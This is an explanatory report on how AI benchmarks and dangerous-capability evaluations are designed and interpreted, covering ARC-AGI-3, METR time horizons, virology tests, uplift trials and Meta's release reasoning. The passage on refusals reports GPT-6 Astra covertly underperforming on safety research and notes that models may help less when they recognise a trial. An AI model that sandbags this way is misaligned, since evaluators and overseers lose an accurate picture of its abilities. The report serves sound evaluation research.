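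A specialised harness can raise scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness. The team reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and counted the better score. They could also study the public games in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how Sol would do on hidden ones.

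### From under 1% to 99.9%

By September the organisers were using two official harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

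The table shows official scores in percent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the December figures.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
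| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the model works out the rules. The organisers had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to solve the games.

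Reasoning effort also mattered much less with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", while its scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, noted that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, took its two scores from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the difference was 55 points, still a very large improvement in about two months.

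ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, since the games are small and closed, with fixed rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but thought the key question was how robust the ability is outside such tests. Faisal reports that the organisers plan a successor to ARC-AGI-3 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

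### What the earlier scores had measured

The scores before September measured how well a model could learn a game while losing much of its own reasoning. To do well, it had to identify what it would need later and write it down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do this, and a common, minimal setup is useful for comparing models. But the need to take notes adds irrelevant difficulty if the scores are used to estimate the most a model can do, because developers can let the model keep its reasoning.

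Some of the failures ARC Prize described in May could have had the same cause. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to develop a theory of the game or carry a lesson to the next level. This explanation is most likely for GPT-5.5, since OpenAI found the problem with its own models. Claude may have been less affected. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

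The harness explains only part of the earlier models' low scores. Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games even when it kept its reasoning, while Astra scored over 96% on the semi-private games with the adapter at every reasoning setting. The earlier models were worse at learning these games, but their near-zero scores exaggerated the difference. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July, called Sol's 7.8% scandalous for a model that was excellent at mathematics and programming, but part of that contrast came from the test.

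Persistent notes can also help a much smaller system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that runs on a single graphics processor without internet access. It saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful programs in files, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, but the two tests differ and Frieder built his system for the benchmark. He credits the result to many design choices, so it is unclear how much the notes alone contributed.

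### AdvScore: checking a test against people and models

A test that is meant to be easy for people and hard for AI can fail in two ways: models may catch up, or the questions may be unfair to people as well. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore to detect both. It uses the same kind of curve as adaptive exams, with a difficulty and a discrimination *a* for each question. The calculation has five steps:

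1. Fit the curve to the answers of humans and models together, so that all of them have an ability on one scale.
2. Take the humans who are above the human average and the models that are above the model average, and find the mean ability of each group.
3. For each question, subtract the models' chance of success at that ability from the humans' chance. Call the difference μ.
4. Measure how much the predicted chances of success vary among the most expert humans. Call this δ. It is meant to penalise ambiguous questions.
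5. Calculate κ = 1 − e^(−*a*), which is close to 1 for a question that separates strong from weak players sharply. (The paper defines κ through the area under the question's information curve, which for this model equals *a*.)

The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ),

and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. A positive score means that skilled people do better than skilled models. Sung and colleagues applied the measure to ten models and four datasets written to be hard for AI. One was their own set of 182 trivia questions, AdvQA.

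| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

For AdvQA, the averages give 0.17 / 1.08 × 1.93, or 0.30, which is close to the published average over individual questions. One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for. People answered Putin, while GPT-4 answered Russia.

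Two of the four datasets had become easier for skilled models than for skilled people. Sung and colleagues repeated the calculation with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe's score started highest and fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least, but its questions are newer, and the study does not show whether they are still hard for AI because it includes no models from after 2024.

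The comparison also depends on who the humans are. Paid online workers and teams of trivia experts answered AdvQA, but only online workers answered Bamboogle. The experts' greater skill may explain part of the difference between the two scores.

The penalty for ambiguity does not work quite as intended, because it lowers the scores of clear questions that separate good experts from very good ones. If a question is so unclear that ability makes no difference, every expert has the same predicted chance of success, so δ is zero. Its score is still near zero, because μ is zero too. In these datasets the penalty reduces scores by at most about a tenth, so it hardly affects the results.

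A more serious limit is that AdvScore cannot find individual questions that are unusually hard for models. On any question where ability helps, the group with the higher average ability is more likely to answer correctly, so the score has the same sign throughout a dataset. This probably explains why every question in AdvQA scored above zero. Differential item functioning is better suited to finding unusually hard questions, because it compares humans and models of equal overall ability on each question.

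AdvScore is more useful for deciding when to replace a whole benchmark. For ARC-AGI-3 in September, the result would have depended on the harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, already above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester on easier games. But AdvScore compares models with above-average people, some of whom may still have been ahead of Astra. With the adapter, Astra was clearly better than most above-average people too.

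## METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index: tasks chosen without regard to model failure

Benchmark makers can also choose tasks because they resemble work that people do, whether or not current models fail them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, took this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper objects that benchmark makers often select tasks that are hard for models relative to people, which biases comparisons between the two. Its examples are Humanity's Last Exam and HellaSwag, an older benchmark in which a model has to pick the right ending for a short text. The paper also objects that many benchmark tasks are artificial, and that benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models released years apart.

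### From working time to a time horizon

METR instead measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Length means how long a skilled person needs, and models that succeed are usually several times faster. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks to cover skills used in software engineering and research. The shortest tasks, such as identifying the shell script among four files, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

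They calculated the horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length, *t*.
2. Each model attempts every task about eight times, and software scores the results.
3. A curve is fitted to the model's successes: *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*), where *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
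4. The value of *h* is the time horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. The curve that fits both figures has *β* = 1 and *h* = 2 hours. It predicts that the model will solve two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

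A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently solve some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

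In the 2025 paper, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every seven months from 2019. An ordinary benchmark could not have compared these two models, because any test GPT-2 could partly do would have been far too easy for o3.

### The figures for November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. This rate is about a tenfold increase each year, whereas doubling every seven months is a little more than threefold. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier update, had already put the pace at about tenfold a year.

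Measurement is getting harder because models fail fewer and fewer of the available tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on its abilities, but the model did too well for the results to establish one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

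With few tasks near a model's limit, its estimated time horizon also depends more on how analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to one statistical setting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

More long tasks would help, but having people attempt them takes a lot of time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For a 27-hour task, that is over 100 hours of skilled work. Two dozen such tasks would take more time than all the human attempts in the 2025 paper, which came to 2,529 hours.

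Models now usually match or beat the people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so METR has added work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but these results are hard to convert into a number of hours.

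### Does adding harder tasks bring selection back?

Adding harder tasks whenever models master the old ones lowers an average score, much as a model filter does. It doesn't necessarily change a time horizon, because the curve takes each task's length into account. Suppose the model in the example above averages 50% on a test with equal numbers of 30-minute, 2-hour and 8-hour tasks. If the test maker adds the same number of 32-hour tasks and the model solves 6% of them, its average falls to 39% but its horizon is still two hours.

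The horizon does change if the test maker selects among tasks of the same length. If METR threw out half of the tasks the model had solved at each length, the model's odds of success would halve and its measured horizon would fall from two hours to one. Such a bias could be large, because Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of equal length vary widely in how hard they are for models.

METR says it needs more hard tasks. Its method still works if "hard" means that a task takes people a long time, but if it means that earlier models failed the task, METR has the problem it criticised in other benchmarks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post by a METR employee, describes the challenge as creating new tasks "from a similar distribution", which suggests that METR wants to avoid that problem. The employee doubts that METR can make such tasks fast enough to measure models' true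 horizons through the end of 2026.

The same post included a guess that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, but the horizon measured in November was only 27 hours. The guess may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for models than their length suggests.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 METR tasks, and used them to estimate each task's difficulty instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They warn that the relationship between length and difficulty could also flatten or steepen among longer tasks. In that case, a doubling from 13 to 27 hours might represent much more or much less progress than earlier doublings.

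This problem affects the units more than the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of the models' abilities without converting them into hours, the result looked almost identical to METR's graph after rescaling.

### What METR's tasks leave out

METR selects tasks that are self-contained and that software can score. This probably makes models look better at real work than they are, because developers can most easily use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, where a computer can check the answer. Such training has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

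Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This is some reassurance about the trend, although software could score even the messier tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

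Task lengths also depend on who is timed. The people METR timed were skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, but they did not know the projects. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

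This difference may help explain a comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons based on METR's graph are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from other test scores, so the ratios are rough. If the companies' figures reflect how long the work takes people who know it well, part of the gap comes from using a different human baseline. The messiness of real work could explain the rest.

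Testers also failed often. On the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR used only the successful ones to calculate task lengths. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the later set, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%, because it implied that the tasks were longer than METR had assumed. Horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individual testers differ from each other.

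The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all tasks equally makes every horizon too long or too short by the same factor, so it does not change how fast horizons grow. An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best testers, its time estimates for those tasks are too short, and both the horizons of recent models and the growth rate are too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

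Leakage could push the results in the other direction. METR keeps some tasks private and uses outside computing services for them only if those services do not retain the data. But its papers describe the topics of many tasks, so a developer could train a model on similar ones without seeing the originals. The model's horizon would then overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar work of the same length.

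### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. It contains 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

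Unlike METR's time horizons, the Remote Labor Index doesn't depend on automatic scoring, and a real client wanted each project done. But Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, because such work is hard to repeat under the same conditions for every agent. If agents are worse at clarifying a vague request than at carrying out a complete one, the index overstates the share of all freelance work they could do.

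The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result thus rose from 6 to about 99 of the 240 projects. The margin of error on the latest score is about 6 points, much smaller than Fable 5.2's lead over the other two models.

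A test can therefore start with a score near zero without having been filtered against models. Humanity's Last Exam also began in single figures, but largely because its organisers had removed the questions that models could answer. On the Remote Labor Index, the 2.5% meant that agents could do very little of this kind of work to a professional standard. The later rise is also easier to interpret, because projects that agents found easy had not been removed from the test.

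Scoring each project as pass or fail hides some progress. An agent that improves from useless to nearly acceptable on every project still scores zero, and a small further improvement can then raise its score sharply. Part of the increase in scores since 2025 may have happened this way. The increase is no less important to a client, who may have little use for a nearly acceptable building plan.

The index also shows that time horizons transfer poorly to other kinds of work. Its median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete more than half of 11.5-hour tasks of the kind METR uses, but the best score on the index is 41.3%. METR expects such differences and thinks that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude.

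Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, got a similar result by testing six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### Do different benchmarks measure different abilities?

Choosing representative tasks would add little to a comparison of models if every benchmark ranked them in the same order. Two studies from 2026 examine how closely benchmark rankings agree.

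Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They checked for convergent validity (tests of the same ability should rank models similarly) and discriminant validity (tests of different abilities should agree less). They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended too much on answer format.

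The capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. For example, tests of knowledge often agreed with tests of reasoning as closely as two tests of reasoning agreed with each other. Knowledge and reasoning may still be different abilities in models, because stronger models tend to be better at both, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing the rankings.

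Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format also predicted agreement between tests better than a shared supposed ability. One benchmark meant to measure social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One of its questions is who is strong if Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the text doesn't say, and a model may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

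Zhu's study of twelve benchmarks, whose average correlation appeared earlier, also tests how well a model's score on one benchmark can be predicted from its scores on the other eleven, using 96 model configurations. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they were built to represent paid work or the use of tools. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in these four, and a summary with three separate factors explained 81%, so the economic benchmarks share most of their information with the rest. The three-factor summary lost its small advantage when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data less well.

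Zhu also looked for a separate economic factor, meaning a pattern shared by the economic scores that general ability didn't explain, and found none under the rule fixed in advance. The models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. A buyer choosing between an old model and a new one may therefore learn about the same from an academic test as from a work-like one.

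Neither study separates benchmarks that were filtered against models from the others, though each includes at least one of Kwa and colleagues' two examples. Desai and colleagues include HellaSwag among their reasoning tests but do not report whether it behaves differently because of how its items were selected. In Zhu's data, Humanity's Last Exam correlates positively with all eleven other benchmarks. In an exploratory three-factor analysis, it had loadings of 0.32 on work-like tasks, 0.28 on academic knowledge and 0.49 on hard reasoning, while GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a loading of 0.95 on academic knowledge and almost none on the other two. This gives no sign that the exam ranks models unusually, but one benchmark is too few to show whether filtering generally leads to unusual rankings.

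Even a larger study of this kind would miss the main effect of a model filter, because a filter that lowered every model's score by 40 points would leave each correlation unchanged.

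## Tests of dangerous biological and cyber capability

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. A low score counts in favour of release, so a model filter that lowers every score could badly mislead developers about whether the model is safe to release.

### When failure is evidence of safety

A rule-out test needs a task that is easier than causing a certain harm, but that anyone able to cause the harm could do. A system that cannot do the task then cannot cause the harm. For example, somebody who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel. Failing to swim a length of butterfly proves much less, because Channel swimmers can use front crawl. Swimming a fast length of butterfly also doesn't show that somebody could cross the Channel.

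A task chosen because models fail it may happen to be a necessary step in an attack, but the way it was chosen gives no reason to think so. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. On a task that is a necessary step, a dangerous model might fail 5% of the time, through bad luck or a poor prompt, and a harmless one 70% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to just under 2%. On a task chosen for its difficulty, a dangerous model might fail 80% of the time and a harmless one 95%. Failure then lowers the chance only from 20% to 17%.

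Even a real step in an attack may not be necessary, because attackers can sometimes get the same result another way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026), a review of companies' safety policies, makes this point about two stages of a biological attack, acquisition and delivery. If three independent routes each work 20% of the time, at least one works 49% of the time. A model that fails a test of one route may still help with another.

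Passing a test can also prove less than it seems to. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so its chance of success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones. Suppose a project has three stages with chances of 30%, 10% and 10%, which gives 0.3% overall. If AI raises the first to 90%, the overall chance is 0.9%. That is still low, because the whole project can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest stage. But it's also three times as high as before, which matters if many people try. A written test of the first stage would detect the improvement there without showing how hard the others are.

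Large developers tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds. In the policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have broadly similar thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 after failing to rule the capability out. When developers have to show that a model is safe, difficulty unrelated to the capability being tested is a serious fault in a test, because it makes the case for safety look stronger than it is.

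### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is among the most widely used written tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released it in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the test, 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images. Contributors often drew on practical problems from their own experiments. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions miss troubleshooting and the unwritten know-how that researchers pick up in laboratories.

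According to eWeek, the questions had to be important and difficult, experts had to validate the answers, and some questions had to use images of realistic laboratory situations. Epoch AI adds that people were not supposed to be able to find the questions on the internet.

None of these accounts mentions a model filter, and the first scores make a strict one unlikely. GPT-4o scored about 30% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which did have a strict filter, the models used in that filter scored only 3–8% when the organisers retested them. Some contributors may still have tried their draft questions on a chatbot and thrown out the easy ones, which would be hard to detect from the scores.

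A low score on the test is poor evidence that a model lacks dangerous ability, even if model failure played no part in choosing the questions. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Most of them would fail the test even though they can do laboratory virology, so a model that fails could have the same practical ability. AI Frontiers raised this objection to companies' thresholds, some of which were becoming so high that a real virologist might not count as a concern.

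Part of the experts' low score may come from the format. In the version that developers usually report, a question can have several correct options. Suppose a question has five options and earns credit only if the test taker judges all five correctly. An expert who is right about each option 75% of the time would score 24%.

The scores in the table come from eWeek for o3, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anterola and colleagues for the other models.

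| Model | Released | VCT score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | about 30 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 52 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61 |

Scores hardly moved for most of a year after o3 and then rose by almost 20 points in nine months, although the evaluators may have used different settings. Scores have stayed below the maximum for 19 months, but GPT-4o already did better than 53% of the experts, and o3 did better than 94%.

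GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a version that SecureBio revised to make shortcuts harder. This suggests that, unlike models in the Ukrainian judges' examination, it was not picking answers from clues in the wording.

AI Frontiers called the VCT a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability and argued that public models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they give hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred had. That follows only if a novice mainly lacks the knowledge of laboratory work that a model has.

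### ABC-Bench: tasks from a threat model

Test makers can also start from a threat model, a description of the steps someone would have to take to cause harm, and turn those steps into tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) does this for three steps on a possible path to acquiring hazardous DNA: designing DNA fragments that fit together, evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and programming a laboratory robot to join fragments.

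Liu and colleagues list seven principles for such benchmarks. For example, the tasks should together represent a chain of steps towards harm, software should score the results if possible, and human experts should do the same tasks. None of the principles requires current models to fail the tasks.

The experts were biologists with a doctorate or similar experience who could also program. They had up to five hours for each task and averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on screening evasion and 20% on the robot task. Every model beat the median expert on each task it attempted. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on the robot task. Models did worst on screening evasion, which had no published method to follow.

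A model filter would have dropped the two tasks that some models had mastered and kept the one they found hardest. The resulting benchmark would have made models appear to struggle with this path, even though they could already do two of the three tested steps better than most of the experts. A perfect score is an important result in a test based on a threat model, so it doesn't justify discarding the task.

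The comparison with experts is rough, because only 9 to 13 people attempted each task. They earned $200 per task, a weak incentive for five hours of difficult work, and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology. A task based on a threat model also may not be necessary to carry out the threat. People can join DNA fragments by hand, so a model that failed the robot task could still help someone with the same step.

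Success on the robot task is more informative, because Liu and colleagues checked it in a laboratory. In three experiments, a person passed the robot's error messages back to OpenAI's o4-mini-high until the model's program ran. The DNA came out as intended each time. The model did better in these experiments than in the simulation, probably because it did not always check its own work in the simulation.

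Refusals make some of the scores hard to interpret. Three of the newer models refused every request on the screening task, even though the prompt hid the task's purpose. Liu and colleagues leave refused answers out of their scores, so they have no result for these models on this task. Counting refusals as failures would have given the models a score of zero, which would not have measured their ability.

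Developers can prevent refusals during testing by giving evaluators a version without safeguards. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a more advanced screening task, such a version scored 69.8%, while the versions with the public safeguards refused every request. A user who got around those safeguards might have access to the ability measured in that test. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, so a low score can also reflect a model's hidden unwillingness.

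### How Meta justified releasing a model

Developers have to use such scores to decide whether to release a model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for a programming model that anyone can download. The model generally did about as well as three other open models, or worse, on biological and cyber tests. On the 101 VCT questions without images, it scored 23.8%, compared with 22% for human experts and 40.7% for the best of the other models. Meta concluded that the risk was "moderate" and released the model.

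This argument does not treat a low score as proof of safety, so hard questions weaken it less. If a test makes all four models look equally weak, the comparison between them still holds. But the comparison shows only that the release adds little to what people can already download, and the models already available could themselves be dangerous. The VCT scores also had margins of error of 6 to 8 points, so a model several points stronger than another could score about the same. If developers kept relying on such comparisons, the accepted level of capability could rise over several releases without anyone deciding that it should.

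One of Meta's cyber tests comes close to a good rule-out test. The models tried to take over ten practice machines. Meta told them what kinds of weaknesses the machines had, and when a model failed a step, gave it that step's result so that it could try the next one. None of the four models took over any of the machines, although on average they completed 41–54% of the steps. Real attackers don't get this help, so the test was easier than the real task in an important way, and failing it is good evidence that a model lacks the ability.

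Other conditions made the test harder. Each attempt was limited to 15 minutes, and the models had just two basic tools. Meta found that longer attempts barely improved results, but acknowledges that better tools might reveal more ability. Meta also did not retrain the model to make it more harmful, though others can do so once they download it.

Meta's four open models solved 18–28% of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Anterola and colleagues report that the best score on that set had reached about 93%. Meta therefore generalises too far when it writes that the results show that current language models struggle with complete attacks.

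### What people achieve with AI help

Uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with a model than with public tools alone. They are expensive, but they test the claim behind most biological thresholds much more directly than a written test.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an early OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a small, statistically insignificant advantage over internet access. Another early trial, by the research organisation RAND, used models from 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable people's plans were.

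The most useful comparison with written tests is a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks based on parts of a virology workflow in a real laboratory. Access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, although those with access made modest gains on intermediate steps. Shortly before, o3 had scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A model can evidently answer questions about laboratory problems without enabling a beginner to do the work.

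AI helped much more when all the work was on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of biological tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The contrast suggests that manual skill and experience were the main obstacles in the laboratory. But the studies used different tasks, so the difference in uplift doesn't measure those obstacles exactly.

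Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because they may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Chan and colleagues think people with some university training in biology could benefit more. They also cite critics who argue that the need for hands-on experience is overstated, because current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. Accurate guidance is important evidence about the model, but the laboratory trial measured whether beginners could use it.

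Amazon ran one of the largest trials, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some used only the internet, some used a model from the start, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

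Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed no material improvement, although experts rated the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases they assessed. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

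Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would work. The statistical rule also counts uplift only when the evidence for it is strong enough, which puts the burden of proof on showing danger. A test meant to rule out danger should instead check whether the trial can exclude an uplift large enough to matter. For new biological plans, Gupta and colleagues compared 49 people with 90. A comparison of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Their correction for testing many outcomes lowers that chance, and the comparison would often miss a smaller improvement.

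Smaller trials can rule out much less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people planned with either a model called Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model offers material help to novices, and cites the small sample and an outlier as reasons for not concluding more. But the small sample also casts doubt on this conclusion, because a trial with ten people in each group would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. And a comparison of two models cannot show that neither one helps, since both might help equally.

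### Information and the whole chain

Anterola and colleagues review both the written tests and the trials, and find that AI gives large gains in information, large enough that some written tests of planning are saturated. Gains in practical and design-related knowledge are substantial and still growing. The measured gains across the whole chain from planning to release are low and uncertain.

Anthropic's own trials come closest to covering the whole chain. Participants' raw scores for written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a factor of 2 as a warning sign. Experts judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so neither the rise towards 2 nor the later decline is strong evidence that the models'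 helpfulness changed. A model may also recognise that it is in a trial and help less than it could.

AI may provide little uplift across the whole chain, because some stages require materials, equipment and manual skill that a chatbot cannot supply. But most tests cover the early stages, and there are no generally accepted AI tests for the later ones. A finding of low uplift therefore depends partly on an assumption about how hard the later stages are. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation and specialised biological software to make those stages easier, so the finding may soon be out of date.

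They therefore decline to set a numerical threshold for biology. No single existing test covers the whole chain, leaves room for higher scores and has been validated across companies. Modern attacks of this kind are also so rare that nobody can check the estimates against real cases.

### Cyber ranges

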